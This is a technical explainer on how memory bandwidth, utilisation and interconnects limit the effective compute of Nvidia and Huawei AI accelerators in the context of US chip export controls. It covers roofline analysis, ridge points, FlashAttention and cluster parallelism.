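# Hardware utilisation, memory bandwidth and the effective compute of states under AI chip export controls

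## Peak performance, effective compute and the chips under control

An AI accelerator is a processor for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the computation in a modern AI model. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used accelerators, and Huawei designs the leading Chinese ones under the name Ascend. The United States restricts which Nvidia chips China may buy, so analysts often compare the two countries by counting their accelerators and multiplying by the speed on the datasheet. That speed is a maximum, and a chip's actual output also depends on how quickly memory and neighbouring chips supply it with data and how many hours a day it spends on work whose results are kept.

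### What an accelerator does

Companies use accelerators for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. For the largest models, this occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, first reading the prompt (prefill) and then producing the answer piece by piece (decode).

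Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying grids of numbers. One addition or multiplication of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s means FLOP per second. Accelerator speeds are measured in trillions (TFLOP/s) or thousands of trillions (PFLOP/s). The H100, Nvidia's flagship of 2022, has a peak of 989 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so it would perform 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day at full speed.

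The H100's peak of 989 TFLOP/s is the product of its number of tensor cores, their clock speed and the operations each core can do per cycle. Tensor cores are Nvidia's units for matrix arithmetic. In the first generation, from 2017, each core multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third in every clock cycle, which takes 64 multiply-and-add pairs (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The H100 has 528 tensor cores running at 1.83 GHz, according to Lockwood's public hardware notes. Dividing 989 TFLOP/s by those two numbers gives 1,024 operations per core per cycle, or 512 pairs, eight times as many as in the first generation. The peak assumes that every core has new numbers ready in every cycle, which no real program achieves.

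The rest of the package supplies those numbers to the arithmetic units. The units sit on a logic die, a single piece of silicon that manufacturers can make no larger than about 850 mm², according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are ordinary memory dies piled on top of one another, sit beside the logic die. The die and the stacks rest on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose thousands of short wires carry far more data than a circuit board could. The H100 has one logic die and five stacks. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, combines two large dies with eight stacks. Separate links connect accelerators to one another, because the largest models do not fit on a single chip.

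Chips' arithmetic speed has improved much faster than their memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the peak 16-bit performance of Nvidia's datacentre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. At those rates, peak performance grows about 127-fold in a decade and bandwidth about 8-fold, so a newer chip has to perform more operations on each byte it fetches to come near its peak.

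### Number formats and the advertised figure

A number format sets how many bits the chip uses for each number, such as 16 in FP16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise and the calculation more prone to error. It also makes the arithmetic faster, and halving the bits usually doubles the chip's peak performance.

Halving the precision usually doubles a chip's peak performance, but designers can favour one format. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, lists a server with eight B300s, the top Blackwell chip, at 36 PFLOP/s in FP8 and 108 in FP4. The same server with the earlier B200 has the same FP8 figure but only 72 in FP4. The B300's peak performance is 2.3 times the H100's when both compute in FP8, but 6.8 times when the B300's FP4 figure is compared with the H100's FP8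 figure.

The larger ratio applies only to work that can use FP4 arithmetic. In December 2025 IFP reported that developers still trained most models in 16-bit formats, and it knew of no flagship model trained in FP4. Inference is easier to move to smaller formats, and part of that move needs no new hardware. Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100, have no FP4 arithmetic, but they can store a model's weights in FP4 and compute in FP8. This halves the bytes fetched per weight compared with FP8 storage, and fetching often limits the speed of inference.

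Programs also mix formats within one run. NVIDIA built the H100 to choose between FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic layer by layer. If a program ran half of its operations in each format, its maximum throughput would be 1,319 TFLOP/s. This is well below the midpoint of the two formats' peaks because the 16-bit operations would take two thirds of the time.

Sparsity is another source of doubled figures. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip work when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. A model without that pattern gains nothing. Nvidia advertises the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s in FP16 and 3,958 in FP8, both marked with a star. According to the starred footnote in NVIDIA (2024), another H100 datasheet, these figures assume sparsity and fall by half without it. The H100's sparse peak in FP16 is therefore the same as its dense peak in FP8, 1,979 TFLOP/s, and copying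 that number without its label risks a twofold error.

Press reports easily mix up figures for different number formats. Huawei's Atlas 350 is a card with an Ascend 950PR chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) presents the card's 1.56 PFLOP/s in FP4 as 2.87 times the speed of the H20, a Hopper chip that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market. However, the H20 doesn't support FP4 arithmetic. The ratio of 2.87 matches the FP16 figures, which are 425 TFLOP/s for the card and 148 TFLOP/s for the H20. In FP8 the ratio is 2.7. Huawei's original claim may well have been fair, and someone may have attached it to the FP4 figure by mistake.

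### From peak to effective compute

For a fleet of identical chips running one kind of program:

**effective compute = N × P × u × t**

N is the number of chips, and P is the peak performance of each chip in the number format the program uses. u is the share of that peak the chips achieve while the program runs, and t is the share of all time they spend in productive use. The product N × P × u × t is an average rate in FLOP/s. For a mixed fleet, the total is the sum of these products for each combination of chip type and program.

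The share u falls when a chip waits a few microseconds for data, and t falls when the chip stands idle after a crash or repeats work that the crash destroyed. For training runs, engineers usually report a version of u as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). Neither share is a fixed property of a chip, since the same H100 can run near its peak on one program and at a tenth of it on another.

Many published comparisons calculate only N × P. Epoch AI, for example, refers to the "effective" compute that Huawei and Nvidia produce, but calculates it from the number of chips and their peak performance, in H100-equivalents. It adds that this on-paper measure leaves out memory, links and software, and that Huawei's real position is probably worse than it suggests.

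Measurements of u are scarcer than datasheets and harder to interpret. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which the H100 reached 700 to 750 TFLOP/s, or 70% to 75% of its 16-bit peak, on large dense matrix multiplications, which are about the easiest work for the chip. They estimate that Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches about 80% of its peak, but this looks too high. The estimate takes a finding by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that the 910C delivers about 60% of the H100's performance, and applies it to the H100's theoretical peak of 989 TFLOP/s. If DeepSeek was instead comparing measured speeds, which seems likelier, the 910C reached 420 to 450 TFLOP/s, or 56% to 60% of its peak of 752. The H100 would then be about 1.7 times as fast as the 910C in use, compared with 1.3 times on paper.

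Accounting for these shares can also reverse the ranking of two fleets, so that the one with the lower peak has more effective compute. An H100 has a peak FP8 performance of 1,979 TFLOP/s, more than twice the 919 TFLOP/s of one version of Huawei's Ascend 950DT. If 1,000 H100s and 1,000 of these 950DTs are both in productive use 90% of the time, running a program that performs 50 operations on every byte it fetches from memory, then memory bandwidth limits both fleets. Each H100's memory delivers 3.35 TB/s, enough for 167.5 TFLOP/s, or 8.5% of its peak. Each 950DT's memory delivers 4 TB/s, enough for 200 TFLOP/s, or 21.8% of its peak.

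- H100: 1,000 × 1,979 TFLOP/s × 8.5% × 90% ≈ 151 PFLOP/s
- Ascend 950DT: 1,000 × 919 TFLOP/s × 21.8% × 90% ≈ 180 PFLOP/s

The Huawei chip does 19% more work than the H100 despite its lower peak. If crashes and repairs cut the Huawei fleet's productive time to 75%, the two would do the same amount. On a program that performs 1,000 operations per byte, memory would no longer limit either chip, and the H100 could do more than twice as much work as the Huawei chip. The example is generous to both chips, since it assumes software that keeps the memory constantly busy. IFP describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters, which would lower both u and t.

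### The chips that recur

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and since December 2024 it has also restricted the sale of HBM, which Chinese designers need for their own chips. The chip limits are based largely on total processing performance (TPP), which is peak performance multiplied by the bit length of the number format. Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for the Chinese market. The H800 kept the H100's arithmetic performance but had slower links. The H20, which came after the rules tightened, kept fast links and fast memory but has only 15% of the H100's peak performance. The H200, which was not cut down for China, pairs the H100's logic die with more and faster memory.

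All peaks in the table are dense, and the link figures count traffic in both directions.

| Chip | Year | FP16 peak (TFLOP/s) | FP8 peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| Nvidia H800 | 2023 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 148 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
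| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2,250–2,500 | 4,500–5,000 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 752 | no FP8 | 128 | 3.2 | 784 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 486 | 919 | 128 | 1.6 | 2,016 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, fastest version | 2026 | 547 | 1,034 | 144 | 4.0 | 2,016 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, Atlas 950 version | 2026 | 486 | 919 | 96 | 4.0 | 1,680 |

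The B300 has a range because Nvidia sells it in eight-chip servers, which have the lower figure, and in racks of 72 chips, which have the higher one.

Link bandwidth figures, like sparse ones, need care because some sources add both directions and others count only one. The H100's 900 GB/s is the sum of 450 GB/s in each direction, whereas Epoch AI's 0.9 TB/s for Blackwell is for one direction only. The two figures look the same, but Blackwell's links have twice the bandwidth. For the 910C, Blablová and Rahman give 540 GB/s and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives 784 GB/s. The second figure is safer because it agrees with Epoch AI's one-way figure of 0.4 TB/s and with Huawei's statement that the 950's 2 TB/s is 2.5 times the 910C's bandwidth.

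Huawei announced the 950 series at 1 PFLOP/s in FP8 in the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). But it lists its 64-chip Atlas 950 cabinet at 58.8 PFLOP/s, or 919 TFLOP/s per chip, and its eight-chip Atlas 650E server at 6.43 PFLOP/s, or 804 TFLOP/s per chip. These figures are lower because Huawei sells the same die with 36, 32 or 28 of its matrix cores switched on, as Lockwood records from the company's white paper. Chipmakers commonly do this to use dies with a few defective cores. Multiplying the number of chips by the announced peak would overstate the peak performance of a fleet of those eight-chip servers by about a quarter.

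Huawei's totals also include the output of the chip's vector units, which handle simpler arithmetic than matrix multiplication. Moving from FP16 to FP8 doubles only the matrix cores' output, so the difference between the two totals equals the matrix cores' FP16 output. For the 950PR, that is about 433 of the 486 TFLOP/s in FP16. This number is fairer to compare with Nvidia's figures, which count only tensor cores.

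According to TrendForce, the 950PR went on sale in March 2026 in the Atlas 350 card, with 112 GB of memory at 1.4 TB/s. These figures are again a little below those for the full version in the table. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) said that a cloud service on clusters of the new chips would open in China on 30 September.

The two 950 chips use the same die but different memory. Xu presented the 950PR, which has the slower and cheaper memory, as a chip for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT as a chip for decode and training. Huawei calls both kinds of memory HBM. Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR, because in a purported photograph of the chip the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies for HBM and look more like LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type. Both chips have versions with a peak of 919 TFLOP/s, and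 in those versions the 950DT can fetch data 2.5 times as fast as the 950PR.

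## How memory bandwidth and data reuse limit a single chip

The 950DT's faster memory makes it 2.5 times as fast as the 950PR on some programs and hardly any faster on others. The speedup depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it fetches from memory.

### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed a formula for the highest speed a program can reach on a given chip:

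**attainable speed = the lesser of P and B × I**

P is the chip's peak performance, B its memory bandwidth and I the program's arithmetic intensity. In the earlier comparison of two fleets, B × I set the speed limit when intensity was 50 operations per byte, and P set it when intensity was 1,000. On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit slopes upward and then runs flat. Engineers call a program memory-bound if it falls under the slope and compute-bound if it falls under the flat part.

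The two parts meet at the ridge point, where B × I equals P, so the ridge point is P ÷ B. For the H100 in FP16, this is 989 ÷ 3.35, or about 295 operations per byte. A program needs at least that much arithmetic intensity to reach the chip's peak.

The formula counts only the bytes that travel between the chip and its main memory. Programmers can therefore raise a program's intensity, without changing its result, by rearranging it so that more data stays on the chip between uses.

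The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the chip fetches and computes simultaneously and continuously, and that the memory runs at full speed, which is hard to achieve. Williams and colleagues list an Intel server with a nominal read bandwidth of 21.3 GB/s that reached 5.9 GB/s on a standard benchmark. On an AMD server they measured 15 GB/s with careful programming, but only 4.8 GB/s when the program neither requested data in advance nor placed it near the right processor. Immature software, such as Huawei's, can therefore waste memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic capacity.

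### Ridge points of the main chips

The table applies the formula to the FP16 figures given earlier. The B300 is the version in eight-chip servers, and the 950DT is the fastest version.

| Chip | Ridge point (operations per byte) | Limit at 10 operations per byte (TFLOP/s) | Limit at 100 (TFLOP/s) | Limit at 1,000 (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 295 | 34 | 335 | 989 |
| Nvidia H20 | 37 | 40 | 148 | 148 |
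| Nvidia H200 | 206 | 48 | 480 | 989 |
| Nvidia B300 | 281 | 80 | 800 | 2,250 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 235 | 32 | 320 | 752 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 304 | 16 | 160 | 486 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 137 | 40 | 400 | 547 |

A chip with a high ridge point reaches its peak speed only on programs that reuse their data heavily, while a chip with a low ridge point reaches its peak on most programs, though that peak may be low. The H200 and the H20 both have lower ridge points than the H100, the H200 because its memory is faster and the H20 because its arithmetic is slower. The H200 is never slower than the H100 and is up to 43% faster. The H20 is up to 19% faster than the H100 on programs with fewer than about 44 operations per byte. On programs with more, the H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast as the H20.

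A workload that performs 100 operations per byte of memory traffic is compute-bound on the H20 but memory-bound on the H100. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a paper on simulating inference, gives this as one reason performance is hard to predict from one generation of chips to the next.

The 950PR has nearly the same ridge point as the H100, with about half of both its arithmetic and its bandwidth. In FP16 it is slower than Huawei's older 910C at every intensity, by a factor of 1.5 to 2, so any gain over the 910C has to come from the smaller formats. Epoch AI argues that Huawei assigned the 950PR to prefill because prefill performs more operations per byte and so loses less to slow memory. The table supports this. The 950PR has 40% of the 950DT's speed at 10 operations per byte and 89% at 1,000. (Huawei's peaks include the vector units. With the matrix cores alone, the ridge points are about 271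 for the 950PR and 122 for the 950DT.)

Ridge points are comparable only within one number format. In FP8, the H100's peak doubles and its ridge point rises to 591, but each number takes one byte instead of two. The same program then performs twice as many operations per byte, so the balance between arithmetic and memory does not change. Mixing the figures can mislead. The H100's sparse FP16 peak also gives a ridge point of 591, and *TileMaxSim* (2026), a paper on software for scoring search results, warns that using this figure would change all of its conclusions.

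### Why matrix-matrix products reuse data and matrix-vector products do not

Suppose a program multiplies two n × n matrices of 16-bit numbers. Each of the n² results takes n multiplications and n additions, which makes 2n³ operations in total. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, which moves 6n² bytes at two bytes per number. The arithmetic intensity is 2n³ ÷ 6n², or n/3 operations per byte. When n is 4,096, that is 1,365 operations per byte, far above every ridge point in the table. The H100 can reach its peak once n is about 890, and the H20 once n is 111.

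Multiplying an n × n matrix by a single vector takes only 2n² operations, but the chip still has to read the whole matrix, which is 2n² bytes. The intensity is about 1, however large the matrix is, because the chip uses each number in it for only one multiplication and one addition. At that intensity the H100 can do 3.35 TFLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak, and the H20 can do 4 TFLOP/s, or 2.7%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a language model with 140 GB of weights that serves one user on A100s, the generation before the H100. Each new piece of text takes 140 billion operations and 140 GB of reading, so the chips run at 0.6% of their peak.

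Multiplying the matrix by several vectors at once restores the reuse. With b vectors, the intensity is nb ÷ (n + 2b), which is close to b when b is much smaller than n. For a matrix with n = 8,192, the H100 needs about 320 vectors to reach its ridge point and the H20 needs 38. In decode, each answer in progress supplies one vector, so the same formula determines how many tokens per second a chip can produce.

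Much of the other work in a model has even lower arithmetic intensity than a matrix-vector product. Adding two arrays, for example, takes one operation for every six bytes moved. Most of the operations in a training step or a prefill are in large matrix products, but the small steps in between can take a good deal of time.

### Keeping data on the chip

The intensity is n/3 only if the chip reads each number from memory just once. But three matrices with n = 4,096 take up 100 MB, more than the H100 can hold outside its HBM. If the chip kept no numbers for reuse, it would have to read two numbers, or four bytes, from memory for each pair of one multiplication and one addition. The intensity would drop to 0.5, and the H100 would run at 1.7 TFLOP/s.

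Chips avoid this with several levels of memory, each smaller and faster than the one before. On the H100, data passes through them in this order:

1. **HBM** holds 80 GB and delivers 3.35 TB/s.
2. **The L2 cache** holds 50 MB on the logic die and serves the whole chip. The hardware fills it automatically.
3. **Shared memory** holds up to 228 KB in each of the chip's 132 multiprocessors, the blocks that contain the arithmetic units. That makes 30 MB in total. The programmer decides what goes into it.
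4. **Registers** hold the few numbers that the arithmetic units are working on.

The cache and shared memory are SRAM, a fast memory made from the same kind of transistors as the logic around it. HBM is DRAM, which is slower but far denser. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) gives the bandwidth of shared memory as 128 bytes per clock cycle in each multiprocessor. For a whole H100 at 1.83 GHz, that is 31 TB/s, nine times the bandwidth of its HBM.

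Programmers exploit these levels by tiling, which means cutting a large matrix product into blocks that fit on the chip. A multiprocessor computes a t × t block of results and keeps the running sums close to the arithmetic units. In each round, it fetches t numbers from each input matrix, multiplies every number in one group by every number in the other, and adds the products to the sums. Each round fetches 4t bytes and performs 2t² operations, so the intensity is t/2 operations per byte.

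A block with t = 128 gives 64 operations per byte. The H100 needs 295, which would require t = 590. The running sums for a block that size, at 32 bits each, fill 1.4 MB, which is too much for one multiprocessor. Neighbouring multiprocessors therefore work on adjoining smaller blocks and share their inputs through the L2 cache, so the HBM has to deliver each input only once for the group.

Tiling doesn't help with steps that use each number only once, so programmers use operator fusion, which combines several steps into one pass over the data. If three separate programs each change every number in an array, the chip reads and writes the array three times, moving 12 bytes per number in a 16-bit format. A fused program does the same arithmetic but moves only four bytes per number and takes a third of the time. Compilers, the tools that translate code for the chip, can fuse many simple steps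 automatically. The gain is smaller in training, where the program still has to store intermediate results that it later uses to work out how to adjust the weights.

### FlashAttention

Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token, a word or piece of a word, to the others in the text. For N tokens, the program computes an N × N table of scores. A function called softmax then turns each row into weights that add up to one, and the program uses them to average information from the tokens. Standard software formerly wrote the table to HBM, read it back for the softmax, wrote the weights to HBM, and read those back for the averaging.

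*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) removed this traffic. One of its tests ran a version of GPT-2 on 64 texts at a time, each with 1,024 tokens and 16 tables of scores. At 16 bits per score, the scores alone fill 2.1 GB, about 100 times the shared memory of the A100 used in the test.

Softmax makes attention hard to compute in pieces, because each weight depends on the largest score in its row and on the sum of the exponentials of all the row's scores. FlashAttention processes each row in blocks that fit in on-chip memory, keeping a running maximum and a running sum. When a new block contains a larger score, it multiplies the earlier sum and output by a correction factor. The result is exact, and FlashAttention never writes the full table of scores to HBM. In the backward pass of training, it recomputes the scores instead of storing them.

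In the GPT-2 test, FlashAttention cut HBM traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, although it performed 13% more operations.

Dao and colleagues also calculated how traffic depends on the size of the on-chip memory. Standard attention moves on the order of N² numbers, and FlashAttention moves N²d²/M, where d is the length of the vector for each token (usually 64 to 128) and M is the on-chip memory available. If d is 64 and M is 100 KB, or about 50,000 numbers, traffic falls roughly 12-fold, not far from the measured factor of nine. They proved that no exact method can improve on this scaling for every size of M. A chip with more SRAM per multiprocessor therefore needs less HBM bandwidth for the same attention work, until something else limits the speed. In their tests, enlarging the blocks beyond 256 tokens did not increase speed further.

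On Nvidia's newer chips, components inside the die now limit performance. Zadouri and colleagues point out that a multiprocessor in the Blackwell B200 performs 8,192 matrix operations per cycle, twice as many as one in the H100, but still reads 128 bytes per cycle from shared memory. By the roofline formula, the ridge point between shared memory and the tensor cores has doubled from 32 to 64 operations per byte. The units that compute exponentials for softmax haven't become faster either. For a typical block of attention, the matrix products and the exponentials now take 1,024 cycles each, whereas on the H100 the matrix products would take twice as long as the exponentials.

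The program FlashAttention-4 computes some of the exponentials on other units and keeps intermediate results in a small new memory beside the tensor cores. It reaches 1,613 TFLOP/s, or 71% of the B200's peak. In September 2026, nearly two years after the B200 appeared, Stashuk, Yu and Shah gained another 7.3% on average on the same chip (*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*).

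The code for FlashAttention and FlashAttention-4 is public, but a version written for one chip may not run on the next. Blackwell can't execute the matrix instructions that the H100 version relies on. Huawei's chips have different cores from Nvidia's, so someone has to write a separate version for them. Until then, they will reach a smaller share of their peak throughput than the hardware allows.

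### The energy cost of moving data

Fetching data also takes energy. The usually cited figures, which Mark Horowitz published in 2014, are for 45 nm chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports them as 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules to read 64 bits from off-chip DRAM and only a few picojoules for a floating-point operation. The DRAM read therefore takes 160 to 325 picojoules per byte.

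These numbers are too high for HBM, which sits much closer to the logic. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists a stack of HBM4, the newest type, at 40 watts and 1,638 GB/s, or 24 picojoules per byte. Its figures for an ordinary DDR5 memory module give 235 picojoules per byte, within Horowitz's range. Arithmetic also uses less energy than it did. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the B300's power at 1,100 watts, so at its FP16 peak the whole chip uses about 0.5 picojoules per operation. Fetching one byte from HBM therefore takes roughly as much energy as 50 operations. The comparison is rough, since the B300 has an older type of HBM and its 1,100 watts include the memory, but it shows that fetching data still takes much more energy than arithmetic, though the gap is smaller than in Horowitz's figures.

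### The memory wall

Engineers call the widening gap between arithmetic and memory speed the memory wall. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, across all of Nvidia's datacentre chips, bandwidth has taken more than twice as long to double as FP16 performance. For the fastest chip of each year, performance doubled every 1.32 years and bandwidth every 2.68. The ridge point, the ratio of performance to bandwidth, therefore rose by 30% a year. Ma and Patterson report that Nvidia's 64-bit performance rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold. Those figures understate the gap for AI, which makes little use of 64-bit arithmetic.

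The long-run trend doesn't hold for every generation. In FP16, the ridge point rose from 156 operations per byte on the A100 to 295 on the H100, but the B300's is between 281 and 312. Nvidia kept bandwidth growing roughly in step with FP16 compute by fitting the B300 with eight stacks of faster HBM, compared with the H100's five. The gap between compute and bandwidth widened for programs that use FP4, because the B300's FP4 peak is three times its FP8 peak, while the bytes per number only halve.

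Memory bandwidth limits a chip partly because of geometry. Arithmetic units fill the area of a die, but the wires to the memory stacks beside it have to leave through its edges, which chip designers call the shoreline. Doubling the length of each side quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge. A square die at the manufacturing limit of about 850 mm² has 117 mm of edge, and the links to other chips need some of it.

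Since the edge can't grow much, designers have had to move more data through each millimetre of it. The first HBM stack, in 2013, had 1,024 data connections and delivered 128 GB/s. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 faster connections and delivers 2,048 GB/s. Bandwidth per stack therefore grew 16-fold in 13 years, doubling every 3.25 years on average, which is close to the 3.3 to 3.4 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for whole chips.

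Smaller dies have more edge relative to their area. Epoch AI reports that Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the 950, probably to lose fewer dies to defects. If the dies are square, this also gives 29% more edge per square millimetre, although the side facing the other die can't be used for memory.

Stacking memory on top of the logic would remove the constraint, because the connections could then cover the chip's whole area. But a stack is harder to cool because it has less surface. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic at a lower speed, which would slow decode only slightly because decode needs few operations per byte.

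### Chips that keep the model in SRAM

Groq and Cerebras, two American chip companies, tried to avoid the memory bandwidth limit by filling their processors with SRAM and keeping the model's weights there. Groq's recent chips can move data at 150 TB/s, 45 times as fast as the H100's HBM. At that speed, even a matrix-vector product can keep a good share of the arithmetic units busy. A comparison based on HBM bandwidth would count such a chip as zero because it has no HBM.

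SRAM's drawback is its low capacity. An SRAM cell usually needs six transistors to store a bit, while a DRAM cell needs one transistor and a capacitor, and on-chip SRAM takes up die space that arithmetic units could use. Groq's first chip held 230 MB, so a model with 140 GB of weights would need more than 600 of them, whereas two H100s could hold it. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer. Its third version holds 44 GB, so the same model would need four wafers. These counts leave little room for the KV cache, the stored record of earlier tokens. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew both designs and that both companies later had to add external DRAM. The speed of that external memory matters again for any data kept there.

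An SRAM design might appeal to a country that can't buy HBM, but it would need hundreds of large logic dies for one model, and China is also short of advanced chipmaking. According to Epoch AI, the best mass-production process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia's next generation of chips uses.

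## Moving data between chips in a cluster

HBM holds far more than SRAM, but the largest models don't fit in one chip's HBM either. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights. In FP8 they take up 671 GB, slightly more than eight H100s can hold. Training needs much more memory because the chips also store a gradient for each weight, which indicates how to adjust it, and running averages of earlier gradients. Training commonly takes 16 bytes per weight in total, so a model of this size would need 10.7 TB, or the memory of 134 H100s. Chips that share a model have to exchange data over links much slower than their memory. An H100 can read 3.35 TB/s from its HBM but send only 450 GB/s to its neighbours.

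### Ways to split a model

Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and different texts to train on. After each step the groups average their gradients so the copies stay identical. In a common variant, fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), each chip stores only a slice of the weights. It collects the rest of a layer's weights from the other chips just before using them and discards them afterwards.

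Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across chips. Each chip multiplies by its own piece, and the chips add up their partial results before the next step begins. This happens several times per layer for every token.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers of the model. Each chip sends only the output of its last layer to the next chip, so little data moves between them. But the later chips are idle at the start of each step, and the earlier ones are idle at the end. Engineers shorten these gaps, called bubbles, by splitting the work into many micro-batches.

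Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, which are the many small networks within its layers, on different chips. A router picks a few experts for each token. In DeepSeek-V3, it picks eight of 256 per layer, and every token also uses one additional expert. Each token's vector has to travel to its experts (dispatch), and the results have to travel back (combine).

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) says that engineers usually design the networks between servers for data and pipeline parallelism, which send modest amounts of data. Tensor and expert parallelism need frequent, fast exchanges, so many operators confine them to a single server.

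### Hiding communication behind computation

A chip can send data while it computes. Communication then costs no extra time as long as

**bytes sent ÷ link bandwidth ≤ operations ÷ computing speed**

This is the roofline condition with link bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth. To run at its FP16 peak, an H100 has to perform about 2,200 operations for each byte it sends (989 TFLOP/s ÷ 450 GB/s), which is more than seven times its ridge point for HBM.

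For example, eight H100s might use tensor parallelism to split one layer of a dense model (one without experts) in which each token is a vector of 8,192 numbers. A typical layer of this width has 805 million weights and takes 1.6 billion operations per token, or 201 million per chip. The H100 reaches 700 TFLOP/s on large matrix products, so the computation for 4,096 tokens takes 1.18 milliseconds. The chips add up their partial results twice, and with the usual method each chip sends 235 MB in total.

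How long this takes depends on the links. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put the usable bandwidth at about 80% of the nominal figure, both for the links inside an H800 server and for the network between servers. If the same holds for the H100, the transfer takes:

- 0.65 ms over the H100's links (360 GB/s usable), which the computation can hide
- 1.47 ms over the H800's links (160 GB/s), which leaves the chips idle for at least 0.29 ms per layer
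- 5.87 ms over a network between servers (40 GB/s), which leaves them idle 80% of the time

Processing more tokens at once doesn't improve the ratio of computation to traffic, because both grow equally. Wider layers improve it, since computation grows with the square of the vector's length and traffic only in proportion to the length. Dividing the layer among more chips lowers the ratio, because each chip computes less but sends about as much data.

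The chip also needs something to compute while the data travels. In tensor parallelism, the next matrix product depends on the sum being sent, so programs split the batch in two and compute one half while they send data for the other.

### Scale-up domains

A scale-up domain is a group of chips joined by the fastest links. It contains eight chips in an H100 server and 72 in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of Blackwell chips that can each exchange data with the others at 900 GB/s in each direction. Traffic that leaves the rack uses a separate network at 100 GB/s per chip, according to Epoch AI. To hide transfer time behind computation, a Blackwell chip running at its FP16 peak must therefore perform about 2,800 operations for each byte it sends within the rack and 25,000 for each byte it sends outside. The gap in bandwidth was even larger in the first version of the rack, the GB200, for which Tom's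 Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists an outside bandwidth of 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second per chip.

The domain ends at the rack because Nvidia connects it with copper. The trade journalist 陶 (2026) writes in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* that Nvidia's signals deteriorate in copper beyond about a metre.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much the slower network could reduce inference speed. They assumed that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token's vector of about 7,000 numbers goes out to nine experts at one byte per number and comes back at two bytes per number. This makes 6 MB per layer, which takes 121 microseconds at 50 GB/s and 6.7 at 900 GB/s. With 61 layers and two half-batches taking turns, a user would get at most 67 tokens per second over the slower network and about 1,200 over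 the faster one. The real difference would be smaller, because the calculation leaves out the delay in sending even a tiny message, which they measured at about 3 microseconds over Nvidia's links.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks. Twelve racks hold 32 chips each, and the other four hold switches. Each chip can send 392 GB/s.

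Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, describe a network with two tiers of switches. Every eight-chip server has seven switch chips, each linked to 16 switches in the second tier. Each second-tier switch has 48 ports, one for each server. The links leaving a server can together carry everything its chips can send, so the network is non-blocking, meaning all chips can send at full speed at once, whichever chips they are sending to. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and the delay is less than a microsecond longer.

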